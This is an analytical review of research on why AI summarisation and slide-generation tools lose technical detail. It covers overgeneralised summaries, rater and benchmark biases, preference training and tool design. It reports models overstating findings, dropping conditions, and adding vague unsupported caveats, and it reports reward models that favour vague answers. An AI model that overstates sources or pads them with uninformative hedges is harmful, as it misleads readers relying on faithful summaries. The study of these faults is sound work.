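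Peters and Chin-Yee also report that newer models tended to do worse. That holds for LLaMA, which went from 31% to 69%. Successive GPT models went from 14% to 30% to 45%, but the newest, ChatGPT-4.5, was at 21%.

The accuracy request, which told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the models compared with the simple request. DeepSeek's rate rose most, from 26% to 67%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. The researchers suggest that naming the error may make it more likely, as when someone tries not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this idea.

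Length could be another reason. A summary counts as generalised if it contains even one broad sentence, so longer summaries are more likely to qualify. If each conclusion had a 10% chance of being too broad, 27% of summaries with three conclusions would count as generalised, and 57% of those with eight. The regression accounts for the model, the request, temperature and retesting, but not for length. If asking for care produces longer summaries, more of them could count as generalised even if their individual sentences were no broader.

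### What the coding measures

Some of the broader wording clearly loses technical content. One trial found that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. That wording would fit easily in a bullet point, but it omits the dose, the placebo comparison, the duration and the null result.

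The coding also counts much smaller changes. In the paper's breakdown by type of change, which covers the four older models, the number of summaries that went from restricted to generalised equals the number that switched from past to present tense in all eight combinations of model and request. A generic is in the present tense by definition, so many of these summaries may also have lost a quantifier. But changing "reduced" to "reduces" is enough to count, and the summary may still give the reader every number and condition.

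The journals' writing conventions affect the results too. Across all 200 abstracts, 108 contained a generalised conclusion, and only 20 of those were medical. So 88 of the 100 abstracts from the other journals were already generalised. Subtracting the medical results in the same way gives the models' scores on these 100 abstracts:

| Source of the text | Medical abstracts, generalised | Other science abstracts, generalised |
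|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 20 | 88 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 88 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 91 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | 83 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | 86 |

With the simple request, almost all the net overgeneralisation by the older models comes from the medical abstracts. Most of the other texts already used general terms, which left little room for an increase. Medical journals often report results in the past tense, and the summaries seem to shift from that convention towards the way other scientists write. The six newer models summarised only medical abstracts, so their high rates may not hold for a physics or engineering paper.

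Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its source but didn't assess whether the broader claims were justified. A present-tense claim about a drug may be correct if ten other trials support it. Peters and Chin-Yee argue that a user who asks for a summary of one text should get that text's claims, which is a reasonable standard for a slide deck. But a summary can fail this standard and still be correct, so Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* overstates the result when it describes up to 73% of the summaries as having "inaccurate conclusions".

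*Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how people and models interpret generic claims, supports a partial defence of the models. Models rated such claims as more credible than people did, which could explain why models use them so freely. DeepSeek-V3.1 often justified its ratings by citing related findings or an established consensus, and in some cases that may be appropriate. But published research under-reports null results, so a model drawing on the wider literature may overestimate the support for a claim. In a slide deck, the audience will also think the source paper showed the general claim.

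### Comparisons with human summaries

People also overstate research when they summarise it, so models' summaries need to be compared with human ones. The 100 medical articles in Peters and Chin-Yee's study already had summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists summarise research for other doctors. These summaries were not significantly more generalised than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries than in the specialists'.

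An odds ratio overstates the difference in how often something happens. If 20% of the specialists' summaries were generalised, a ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 55%, which is less than three times as many. The ratio also varies a lot between models. The regression results imply about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The comparison leaves out Claude, which did best on the abstracts. The human sample is just as selective, because specialists writing for doctors are probably more careful than university press officers.

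In a wider comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) also finds that human summaries beat the average of five models on informativeness and faithfulness across five datasets. The published human summaries might have been in the models' training data, so the researchers repeated the test with new ones. The human advantage on both measures grew in every dataset. The average could be low even if one of the models is good, but the result still makes it harder to argue that summarising inevitably loses this content.

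Professional science writers reached a similar conclusion in a less formal trial. The press office of *Science*, a journal published by the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), sends reporters short briefs about new papers. Abigail Eisenstadt, a senior writer there, led a year-long test of whether ChatGPT Plus could write them. As she explained in Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science’ magazine experiment says about the future of AI*, the team gave it about 64 papers that the office's writers had already covered, using three fixed prompts: one for a general summary, one for a more precise summary for a high-school reader, and one for a summary that followed the office's template.

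Writers on the SciPak team rated the results from 1 to 5 on how compelling they were and whether they could fit into the press package. The average scores were all between 2 and 3. In *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?*, Eisenstadt (2025) concluded that the tool "did not meet SciPak's standards".

In one of the errors, ChatGPT clearly overgeneralised. A paper had reported a correlation between higher body mass index in childhood and schizophrenia, and ChatGPT proposed the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds". It also called so many papers "groundbreaking" that the team eventually told it to stop. It did better on review articles, perhaps because their authors had already interpreted the research.

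Eisenstadt's main complaint was that the summaries lacked context, while the astrophysicists wanted less of it, but the two complaints may be compatible. Eisenstadt wanted to know how a study fits into its field, which is close to the question about existing models and theories. Experts rated that question at 3.8, and the models' summaries scored only 1.6 on it. The astrophysicists considered the broad background unnecessary. A model that supplies general background but omits the relation to earlier findings would disappoint both Eisenstadt and the astrophysicists.

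The trial is weak evidence about how often such errors happen, because the writers knew which summaries came from ChatGPT and compared them with their own. In Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science's press team won't be using AI to write releases* (2025), Eisenstadt defended having the writers make the comparison, arguing that only someone who knows the paper would notice that a summary had left out the sample size or the fact that the study was in mice. Knowing the paper does help in detecting omissions, but the writers still had a stake in the result. The trial would have been stronger if people who had read the papers but not written about them had judged unlabelled summaries.

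The team also did not use reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, or include example briefs in its requests. As of November 2025, it had no plans to repeat the trial.

### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated the salience study, Peters and Chin-Yee's study or the AAAS trial on models from late 2025 or 2026. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) adopts the method of shortening text, but applies it to answers on contested topics rather than summaries of documents. The best recent evidence therefore comes from related tasks, and it is mixed.

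The closest match is *From 'May' to 'Is'*, in which Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the certainty of original and rewritten sentences. They gave five models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports to paraphrase or to rewrite for a news reader or a patient. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version sounded more certain. Its judgements matched the consensus of human annotators better than the average individual annotator did, although the annotators often disagreed.

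When paraphrasing scientific findings, the models changed the level of certainty in 37.5% to 64% of cases. When they rewrote findings for news, the highest rate rose to 75%. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to reduce it. In one example, a radiology report listed lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase presented it as the cause.

These tests largely remove the need to shorten, since a paraphrase of one sentence has room for "may". That makes them useful for testing whether models prefer general wording even when space is not a constraint. However, most of the models were small, and one was LLaMA 3.3, which also did worst in 2025. It had the highest average rate of distortion in these tests, 49%. GPT-5.4 nano had the lowest, 30%, and tended to keep phrases such as "we find" from the source.

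Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in the medical sentences. Claude 4.5 Haiku made 20% of them more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A tool that rewrites its own summaries could accumulate errors in the same way. In the scientific sentences, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase.

Advice to users has also become less clear. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended a temperature of 0, the setting that makes a model's output least random, because it reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a setting of 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable next token, which has nearly the same effect, increased distortion. The studies measured different things in different models, so both results could be right, but together they don't support a general rule about temperature. Instructions to preserve certainty helped in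 the 2026 tests but didn't solve the problem.

AI research agents, which search for sources and write reports on them, show the same fault. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) describes reports that drop the experimental conditions from a finding and present it as a general conclusion, sometimes with phrases like "definitively proves". The problem was worse when agents were asked which of two methods is better, which pushed them to justify a choice, and when they were asked for an overview, which led them to generalise from single findings to a whole topic. Most requests for a slide deck are more like requests for an overview.

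The strongest counter-evidence comes from recent GPT models, which can be too cautious. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review, then counted the qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported. In paragraphs analysing results, the originals had 0.04 of these per 100 words, compared with 0.08 in Claude Opus 5.5's revisions, 0.47 in GPT-5.5's and 1.30 in GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Astra also weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims.

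The number of unsupported qualifications depended mostly on the request. When the researchers asked only for polishing, no model added more unsupported qualifications than the originals contained. When they asked for scientific accuracy, without mentioning review, GPT-6 Astra reached about 80% of its level under the peer-review request. In 2025, by contrast, asking for accuracy had made most models' conclusions broader. The newer results don't show that this effect has disappeared, because revising a paragraph is a different task from summarising a paper, but they do show that models have no fixed tendency to make every claim bolder.

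However, extra caution doesn't necessarily restore technical detail. Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's revisions against the full papers. The claims it had withdrawn were mostly overstated, but most of the added qualifications they checked gave a careful reader no new information. On the leak-detection slide, a similar qualification would be "further validation may be needed" instead of "plastic pipe not tested". The vague caveat takes up about as much space, but an engineer reading it wouldn't know what to check.

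### Possible origins of the pattern

The pattern could come from the models' training text. Scientists often generalise beyond their evidence, as the 88 abstracts with generalised conclusions suggest, and a model trained on their papers would learn to do the same. This explanation fits the way the older models moved medical findings towards the style of other journals, but it doesn't easily explain why Claude and LLaMA models differ so much, since they presumably learned from much of the same literature.

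Later training could explain the difference between developers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that preference training rewards confident, widely applicable answers over precise and heavily qualified ones. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, still a research preview when they tested it, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. A single preview model is weak evidence, since it differed from the others in many ways. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* cites work by Peter and colleagues (2026) showing that the topics a model emphasises shift between stages of later training. Testing the same model on the same papers before and after preference training would show whether it starts to omit statistics and conditions at that stage.

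If people use these models to write papers, the pattern may also feed back into the scientific literature. *SciZoom* (2026) compares machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Words such as "may", "suggest" and "possibly" fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, which is only about one fewer such word in every dozen 200-word abstracts. Stock phrases changed much more. For example, "existing methods often" appeared 10.3 times as many times, while the collection grew by a factor of only 1.68. The comparison can't separate the effect of language models from other changes in how researchers write, but a tool that summarises the newer abstracts has slightly fewer cautious words to preserve and more filler to remove.

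## The view that judges reward decks that look clear

If preference training teaches models to write broadly, as Peters and Chin-Yee suspect, whoever rates the outputs is part of the cause. A rater who hasn't read the source can see whether a slide is clear and attractive, but not whether it leaves out an important condition. If ratings like these decide which outputs count as good, developers could unintentionally build tools that write smooth but vague slides.

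This argument holds only if raters prefer clear-looking text to specific text, training passes that preference on to the model, and customers choose products in the same way. There is fairly good evidence that raters like text that is easy to read and well presented, but much less that they prefer it to more specific text. The evidence on training is mixed, and there is almost none on how customers choose.

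### Ranking five decks in three minutes

The most relevant study of slide raters is a small one in which Chen and colleagues checked PresentBench against human judgement. People ranked decks from five systems (NotebookLM, Gamma, Doubao, Qwen and PPTAgent) by overall quality for 24 of the benchmark's 238 tasks. They typically took about three minutes per ranking.

Three minutes for an 18-slide deck allows ten seconds per slide. The source material averages about 15,000 words, which would take an hour to read at 250 words a minute, so the participants can't have checked much of a deck against it.

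Chen and colleagues compared the human rankings with those from PresentBench using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation between different people's rankings was 0.664. The researchers also recalculated the benchmark's rankings, leaving out one of its five component scores each time.

| Score left out | Agreement with people |
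|---|---|
| None | 0.532 |
| Fidelity | 0.673 |
| Correctness | 0.554 |
| Presentation fundamentals | 0.490 |
| Completeness | 0.477 |
| Visual design and layout | 0.453 |

The benchmark matched people's judgments best when it didn't score whether the slides' claims came from the source. Chen and colleagues think the participants relied on what they could see quickly, such as structure and layout. They conclude that a quick ranking can't measure accuracy, not that accuracy is unimportant.

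That explanation is plausible, but the fidelity score may be part of the problem, because it can favour decks with little content. Qwen had by far the lowest completeness score of the five systems, yet its fidelity score was within a point of NotebookLM's. Careful raters might also rank a nearly empty deck last, in which case removing the fidelity score would bring the benchmark closer to their rankings too.

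Leaving out completeness lowered the agreement, so people may have noticed missing content. But the five systems rank in the same order on average completeness as on average visual design, so participants could have produced much the same rankings by picking the best-looking decks. The sample is also small. Swapping two neighbouring decks in an otherwise identical ranking of five changes the correlation by 0.1, so the rise of 0.14 from dropping fidelity reflects fairly small changes in order.

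### Automatic judges that don't see the source

Researchers often use a model to judge slides because human ratings are slow and expensive. *PPTAgent* (Zheng, Guan et al., 2025) introduced one such method, PPTEval, which scores content, design and coherence from 1 to 5. For content, a model first describes how much information a slide holds, how clear its language is and how relevant its images are. GPT-4o then scores the slide from that description, without the source document.

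The content score also depends on pictures. A slide that is "clear and complete but lacks visual aids" gets 3 points, and higher scores require images. The specific version of the leak-detection slide in the first section has no image, so it would get at most 3. The flattened version could score higher if it included a photograph of a water main.

Zheng and colleagues compared PPTEval's scores with those of four graduate students, who rated images of slides from 250 decks on the same criteria. The average correlation was 0.71, with 0.90 for design and 0.70 for content. This shows that a model can reproduce people's judgements of how slides look and read, but not that either the model or the students would notice a missing result.

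When Chen and colleagues scored the same decks with both methods and converted the results to a 100-point scale, PPTEval's scores were consistently higher than PresentBench's. PresentBench's marking is strict, so the gap alone doesn't prove that PPTEval is too lenient. The rankings are more informative. Agreement between PPTEval's rankings and people's was only 0.303, and it was slightly lower, at 0.258, for a model that ranked the five decks directly.

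The drop from 0.71 to 0.303 is probably due to differences in the decks the two studies used. Zheng and colleagues' sample mixed real presentations with output from their own tool and from an older method, while Chen and colleagues' participants compared five decks made from the same document. Small differences between decks are harder to score on a five-point scale. A developer who tunes a tool to PPTEval may therefore improve neither the technical content of its slides nor their appeal to people.

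### What readers like in simpler text

Studies of plain text are a better test of whether people prefer general wording because layout doesn't affect the results. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) had GPT-4o-mini simplify expert-written summaries of language-processing papers. Readers from other scientific and technical fields then compared the simplified versions with the originals.

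The readers found the model's version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgements and simpler in 70. They were less sure which version sounded more natural, seeing no difference in 42 judgements and preferring the original in 14.

Im and Färber report that the simplification replaced terms such as "latent variables" and "NP-hard", a precise label for a class of very difficult computing problems, with generic paraphrases. One of their examples, however, keeps the term and explains it, describing a problem as "very complex and difficult (NP-hard)". The same example keeps a result of 86.6% but calls it "accuracy", although the original reports an F1 score, which combines two kinds of error. It also adds that the system performed "quite well".

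These preferences don't clearly show a taste for vagueness. On the question about understanding, readers chose the version that made the paper's main objective easier to grasp, and a reader can grasp an objective without the technical details. Many of the edits must also have been light, because the wording overlap between the original and the model's version averaged 0.949 (1 means identical) in the 47 summaries that Im and Färber analysed further. Some readers may simply have liked seeing abbreviations spelled out.

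Computer scientists also edited those 47 summaries, restoring technical terms where accuracy required them, but no readers from other fields rated the edited versions. Comparing these with the model's versions would help show whether people want fewer technical terms or just want the terms explained.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested vagueness more directly. They collected 100 questions, mostly about language-processing research, and had GPT-4o write pairs of answers that differed mainly in how specific they were. The vague answers made many broad claims, and the others made fewer, more concrete ones. Three people and several models judged each pair. The models chose the vague answers much more often than the people did.

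This is the best evidence against the claim that human raters want vague text. However, raters who see a specific answer beside a vague one can tell what the vague one lacks. The same raters might accept a vague slide when they see only one deck, because they have nothing to compare it with.

People seem to like text that looks organised. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train preference models, when only one of the two answers had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time, which doesn't fit the idea that raters push models away from technical language. Because these comparisons are ordinary training data, the answers with lists or jargon may also have been better in other ways.

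### How ratings could change the model

Raters could make models more generic without ever choosing a vague answer over a specific one. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people have a typicality bias, meaning that they favour familiar, predictable text even when it is no more correct. They model the reward for an answer, leaving aside random noise, as

*r* = *u* + *α* log *p*

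Here *u* is how useful the answer really is, and *p* is the probability that a model gives it before preference training. If *α* is above zero, raters give extra credit for predictable text.

To estimate *α*, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. Both answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The estimate was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which of two models supplied the probabilities. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than an answer one standard deviation less typical.

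In theory, training on such ratings produces a model that gives an answer with probability proportional to

*p*<sup>*γ*</sup> × exp(*u* / *β*), where *γ* = 1 + *α* / *β*

The constant *β* sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Since *γ* is greater than 1, training makes common answers more common. Suppose a model originally wrote "fell significantly" 60% of the time and "fell by 12%" 40% of the time, and that both were equally useful. After training with *γ* = 3, it would write "fell significantly" 77% of the time, even though raters saw no difference in quality.

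The example depends on the vague phrase being more predictable, which may not be true when a model summarises a document. A phrase's probability depends on the whole prompt, including the source. If the source contains "fell by 12%", copying the figure may be more predictable than paraphrasing it.

The bias also looks weakest in summarisation. *Verbalized Sampling* measures how often five models, before any preference training, assigned a higher probability to the answer raters preferred. In a dataset of human-rated summaries, they did so for 51.6% to 56.4% of pairs, where 50% is chance. In three other datasets, the range was 56.2% to 61.7%. With 2,500 pairs per dataset, the margin of error is about two points, so the lowest summary result is indistinguishable from chance. Typicality bias could plausibly explain stock phrases like "strong results", but it explains missing numbers less convincingly.

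Training can also exaggerate what raters like. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices and then use its scores to adjust the language model. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs. The study's five features, which included vagueness, length and flattery, had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. A language model trained on those scores could learn to be vague even though its human raters disliked vagueness.

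This problem looks fixable. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which a deliberately vague answer is rejected, the disagreement over vagueness fell by 22.8 percentage points and the reward models' general benchmark scores barely changed. These reward models were built on open models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, so newer ones may already behave differently.

Other evidence suggests that preference training is not the main stage at which writing becomes predictable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) followed two families of small models through supervised fine-tuning, in which models learn to imitate example answers, and then through preference training. The models wrote short stories at each stage, and an unrelated model was used to measure how improbable each token was.

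| Model family | Change in surprise after imitating examples | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | −9.2% | −7.0% |
| Zephyr | −24.9% | −24.0% |

Both changes are relative to the original model, so almost all of the fall came from imitating examples. Preference training did make the stories more familiar to each family's own final model. But when the trained models judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one grew by less than one percentage point. Short stories from small models are very different from technical summaries, but the results are a reason to examine the example answers as well as the ratings.

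### Rewards for layout

Some slide tools now use models trained specifically to make slides, and parts of that training don't assess content at all. *Building Presentation Intelligence for High-Quality Slide Generation* (2026), from Peking University and Alibaba, describes a final training stage meant to improve "first-impression visual quality". This stage rewards only slide proportions, white space, separation of elements, visual balance and readable fonts, so a deck with no numbers in it could get full marks.

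The researchers did pay attention to content in an earlier stage, when they trained their models on example decks from stronger models. For some of those decks, they gave the stronger models strict rules about staying close to the source. This stage raised the two models' best PresentBench scores by 7.45 and 9.35 points. But when the researchers filtered the examples, they checked for rendering failures, overflow and overlapping elements, not for missing facts. The main results for the final stage cover only the five layout measures, so they don't show whether making the slides look better made them lose content.

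Similar projects vary in how much they reward appearance. *AeSlides* (2026) also trains a model on layout rewards, and its human evaluation focuses on layout. *Learning to Present* (2026) uses scores from Claude Opus 4.6 for "executive-ready" formatting as part of its reward, but it also includes scores related to content.

Layout is probably a popular target because it is easy to measure. A short program can detect two overlapping text boxes, but checking whether a deck has kept the right conditions requires a person or another model to identify which conditions in the source matter. Developers may therefore improve layout faster than content even if they consider both important.

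### What customers choose

None of these studies compares which slide products people buy, or keep using, with how much content the products preserve. The rankings in PresentBench come closest, but the participants weren't choosing a product to buy and didn't have to present the deck.

Customers could be better or worse judges than the participants. Someone making slides from their own paper will probably notice if the main result is missing, but someone using a tool to avoid reading a paper won't, and may be happy with a deck that an expert would find useless. Market pressure on tools to preserve content depends on how many customers are in each group, which these studies don't measure.

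Customers who choose by appearance wouldn't necessarily get decks with less content. Across the eight systems in PresentBench, the rankings for visual design and completeness have a correlation of 0.86, so the better-looking products also tended to include more of the requested content. Well-funded teams may do both better. A single team might still have to choose between working on layout and working on content, but the comparison gives no sign that products look better by leaving material out.

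### When clarity is the better choice

A preference for clear text can also be a correct judgement of quality. A slide that keeps every condition doesn't help an audience that can't take it in. For Im and Färber's readers, who worked outside computer science, "hidden elements" may have conveyed more than "latent variables". At least one of PresentBench's instructions also limits each slide to six bullet points.

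It is hard to tell whether people like clear text for good reasons or bad ones. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government service where people compare answers from different models, warns that the effect of style is "difficult to disentangle from genuine user preference". If people choose a well-organised answer because it is easier to use, correcting the ratings for style would remove useful information.

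This reply is convincing about what is on the slide, but less so about what is missing. An engineer who saw both versions of the leak-detection slide would probably pick the one with the detection rate and the spacing limit, but the same engineer could reasonably call the flattened version clear if it were the only one they saw.

The time judges have also matters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that hurried raters may rely on superficial features, so a quick rating may not match what the same person would want after checking. Chen and colleagues could test this by having people rank the same decks twice, once in three minutes and once after reading the source. If flattened decks kept their places, the preference for clarity would look informed. If they fell, they had probably ranked well at first only because nobody could see what was missing.

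## The view that the tool's design is the cause

The model inside a slide tool can only use what the surrounding software gives it. The software determines which parts of the file the model reads, when the model has to choose an outline, and how much text each slide can hold. On this view, those design decisions cause most of the loss of technical content. If so, developers should be able to recover the lost content by keeping a capable model and changing only the software around it.

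Some earlier results fit this prediction. Liang and colleagues tested five deck-making methods, whose scores on questions about stated facts differed by up to 34 points with GPT-4o and up to 15 points with the newer GPT-5. Vats and colleagues ran DeepPresenter and PPTAgent on the same model, and the two differed widely in coverage but scored almost the same on the quiz. Better software may therefore do more for a paper's main points than for its details.

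### Five tools and the same textbook

*AI-Generated Slides*, from May 2026, contains the fullest comparison of everyday products. The researchers, all computing educators, used five tools to turn four chapters of an online web-programming textbook into slides. The chapters came from a course at Aalto University in Finland, and each deck had to support a 10- to 15-minute lecture segment. In the prompt, the researchers described the course and the segment's length and asked for some exercises at the end.

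Two of the tools, Cursor and Claude Code, are coding assistants that write and edit files on the user's computer. The researchers asked them to use Quarto, a program that builds slides from text files. They asked Claude's ordinary app and Microsoft 365 Copilot for a PDF or PowerPoint file. NotebookLM had no slide function at the time, so the researchers assessed the slides that appear in its narrated videos.

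| Tool | Accuracy | Completeness | Teaching quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM (video slides) | Generally accurate | Very incomplete | Very problematic |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Generally accurate | Incomplete | Problematic |
| Claude app | Mostly accurate | Somewhat incomplete | Mostly acceptable |
| Cursor | Accurate | Complete | Strong |
| Claude Code | Accurate | Complete | Strong |

The incomplete decks show several kinds of flattening. NotebookLM's slides explained HTML's top-level heading tag but not the lower levels. The video spent a long time introducing and motivating the topic, often used vague language, and mostly showed high-level processes in its diagrams. Copilot's slides included several large pictures of birds but few concrete examples, although the textbook follows each concept with code. Some of the slides referred to examples that were missing. The Claude app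 also left out examples, and some of its slides went straight from a general description to the benefits.

One of the Claude app's omissions almost certainly came from the software. A slide listing the main HTML elements was missing their names, leaving lines such as "– Declares document type". HTML puts element names in angle brackets, and the researchers think the brackets caused a rendering problem. The model had presumably written the names, and a later step removed them.

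Cursor's slides included many examples, diagrams taken mostly from the textbook, and presenter notes that nobody had requested. The researchers wondered whether the slides were "too complete", but an instructor can easily delete material. Claude Code did nearly as well, though its slides lacked some relevant information.

The result that best fits this view concerns only NotebookLM. When the researchers used its chat window to ask for written descriptions of the slides, it produced descriptions comparable to the other tools' output. NotebookLM therefore did much better in text than in video when given the same chapters. It may use different models for the two functions, but this result makes it unlikely that the product couldn't identify the important material.

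### Other reasons the coding assistants did well

The comparison between the tools is weaker evidence because it doesn't hold the model fixed. *AI-Generated Slides* names only one model, Sonnet 4.5 in the Claude app. Cursor and Claude Code may have run on other models, so some of their advantage could come from the model rather than the software.

The subject also suited the assistants. The source was a text file about programming, a good lecture on it needs a lot of code, and Quarto let them produce slides much as they produce programs. A deck about a clinical trial or a bridge design might not benefit as much.

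The coding assistants may also have kept more content because they left some slides too full. The Claude app kept revising its deck until everything fit on the screen. Some of Cursor's slides ran outside the frame or had code in very small type, and some of Claude Code's needed scrolling. Making everything fit means shortening something, and examples take up a lot of space.

The ratings are written judgements, not counts of missing facts. Two researchers together examined at least two sets of slides from each tool, then the course instructor reviewed their notes and evaluated the rest. They knew which tool had made each deck. The gap between "very incomplete" and "complete" is probably too large for bias to explain, but the gap between the Claude app and Claude Code is less certain. The NotebookLM rating is weak evidence about the slide decks the product makes now.

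Students then rated slides in real lectures, but only slides made by Cursor, Claude Code and the instructor. The AI slides and the instructor's slides both averaged 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, and students couldn't reliably tell them apart. Students tended to give lower ratings to slides they thought were AI-made, whether or not they were.

These equal ratings are weak evidence of completeness. The instructor had edited the AI slides beforehand and added live coding and spoken examples during the lecture, so a student might never notice an example missing from the slides. The researchers also didn't measure learning. The ratings do suggest that an instructor can edit a complete AI draft into slides that students like as much as the instructor's own.

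### How tools read long files

Some tools lose content before the model starts to write. A tool that doesn't give the model the whole file typically splits it into passages and searches for those that match a query. This works well when one passage contains everything a slide needs. In the invented leak study, a search for the detection rate would find the 81%. If the researchers had discussed plastic pipe ten pages later, the same search could easily miss that discussion, and the slide would overstate the result.

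Products also limit how much text they accept. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Copilot in PowerPoint* says that Copilot can process only a certain number of words per prompt, and refers users with long files to its advice on document length. Gamma's *Generate from text*, which is for developers who connect their own software to Gamma, gives a limit of 100,000 tokens, which may be lower for some requests. That is about 170 pages if the source is as dense as those in PresentBench. A research paper or textbook chapter would fit easily, but a long technical manual might not.

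Even when the whole file fits in the model's context window, the model may use some parts better than others. In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Liu and colleagues gave models questions with 20 passages each, one of which contained the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76% of questions correctly when that passage came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it came tenth. It answered 56% correctly with no passages at all, so providing the passages did not improve its accuracy when the answer was in the middle.

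*NoLiMa* (2025), by Modarressi and colleagues, made the task harder by wording the questions differently from the sentences that answered them, so models couldn't find the answers by matching words. GPT-4o's score fell from 99% on short texts to 70% at 32,000 tokens, which is longer than the average PresentBench source but shorter than many reports.

Today's slide tools run on much newer models, so neither set of figures is a good estimate of how much these tools miss. In both tests, the model also had to find only one fact at a time, whereas a slide tool has to choose among hundreds. If the problem persists, decks should lose more from the middle of a paper, where the methods and conditions usually are, than from the abstract and conclusion. This pattern would look very similar to a preference for general statements.

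The slide studies don't provide good evidence on this point, and the documents in SlidesGen-Bench are too short for position to matter much. It would be easy to test this better by moving the same section to different places in a long report and checking whether the deck still includes it.

### Planning before reading the details

The order of the steps can also cause omissions, as when Zhao and colleagues' system writes its outline before searching the full text. SlideLab, built by Vats and colleagues, avoids this by having its planner read the whole paper first. Another model call checks the chosen plan against the paper, and the model that writes the slides then follows the plan one slide at a time.

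The planner reads the paper in up to 60 rounds. If it reaches that limit, it has to write the plan from what it has gathered. SlideLab's slide writer and editing step have similar limits.

Vats and colleagues tested the parts of SlideLab by removing them one at a time (ablation). They judged the results with ConfArena's overall score, which combines six measures: unsupported or incorrect content, figure errors, design, use of figures, flow between slides, and coverage. For each paper, they ranked the decks on every measure, converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged them.

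| Version of SlideLab | 100 papers, several models | 30 papers, one model, GPT-5.4 as judge | 30 papers, one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| No planner | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| No layout check | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| No editing step | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Only the paper's own figures | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

Removing the planner lowered the score the most in all three tests. The 30-paper tests are more convincing because MiMo-V2.5-Pro did all the text work in them, and the score still fell by 0.21 with one judge and 0.16 with the other. In the 100-paper test, GPT-5.5 did the planning and MiMo-V2.5-Pro wrote the slides, so removing the planner also removed most of GPT-5.5's contribution.

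It isn't clear how much of that fall comes from lost content. Coverage is one of six equally weighted measures, so even the largest possible change in it would move the overall score by only about 0.17. The fall was larger than that with GPT-5.4 as the judge, so some of it must have come from other measures, such as flow. Vats and colleagues report only the overall score for these versions, so coverage could account for most of the rest or none of it. The ablation is good evidence that planning leads to better decks, but only suggestive evidence that it saves technical detail. Quiz results for SlideLab without its planner would show much more directly whether it does.

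The comparison with other systems also favours the design view. SlideLab scored 0.78 in the 30-paper test with MiMo-V2.5-Pro alone, while PPTAgent and DeepPresenter, both using GPT-5.5, scored 0.38 and 0.30. DeepPresenter also used about four times as many tokens per deck as SlideLab in its main configuration, so greater computation alone doesn't explain the difference.

Human judges partly agreed with the ranking. Fifteen volunteers compared decks from SlideLab, DeepPresenter, Kimi Slides and Manus, with the source paper available. Some were judging decks made from their own papers. They chose the deck they would use for a real talk, considering coverage, correctness and design. SlideLab won on 23 of the 30 papers and Kimi Slides on the other seven. The volunteers knew the researchers, but the decks were unlabelled, which should reduce any bias.

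### Checking the finished deck

None of the ablations removes SlideLab's final check of the slides against the paper, so the effect of that check is unknown. The check misses some errors, since ConfArena's judge still found about 14 unsupported or incorrect items in a deck of average length.

The check might even make a deck vaguer, because the easiest way to fix a wrong number is to delete it. To catch omissions, a tool would also have to list the paper's important facts and look for each one in the deck. ConfArena's examiner already does something similar when it scores coverage. A slide tool could run this second check before showing the deck to the user, although a model that missed a caveat when making the slides could miss it again when making the list.

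Google has taken a different approach by giving users more chances to check the plan. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini Notebook adds review step before rendering slides and videos*, describes a change announced on October 19. Until then, the product went more or less directly from a request to a finished deck. Now it can suggest topics from the sources in the chat, and a "Review" option lets users read the outline and ask for changes before the slides are made. Google's example is adding an executive summary at the beginning. Rijo notes that the announcement doesn't explain whether the suggested topics draw on every source in the notebook.

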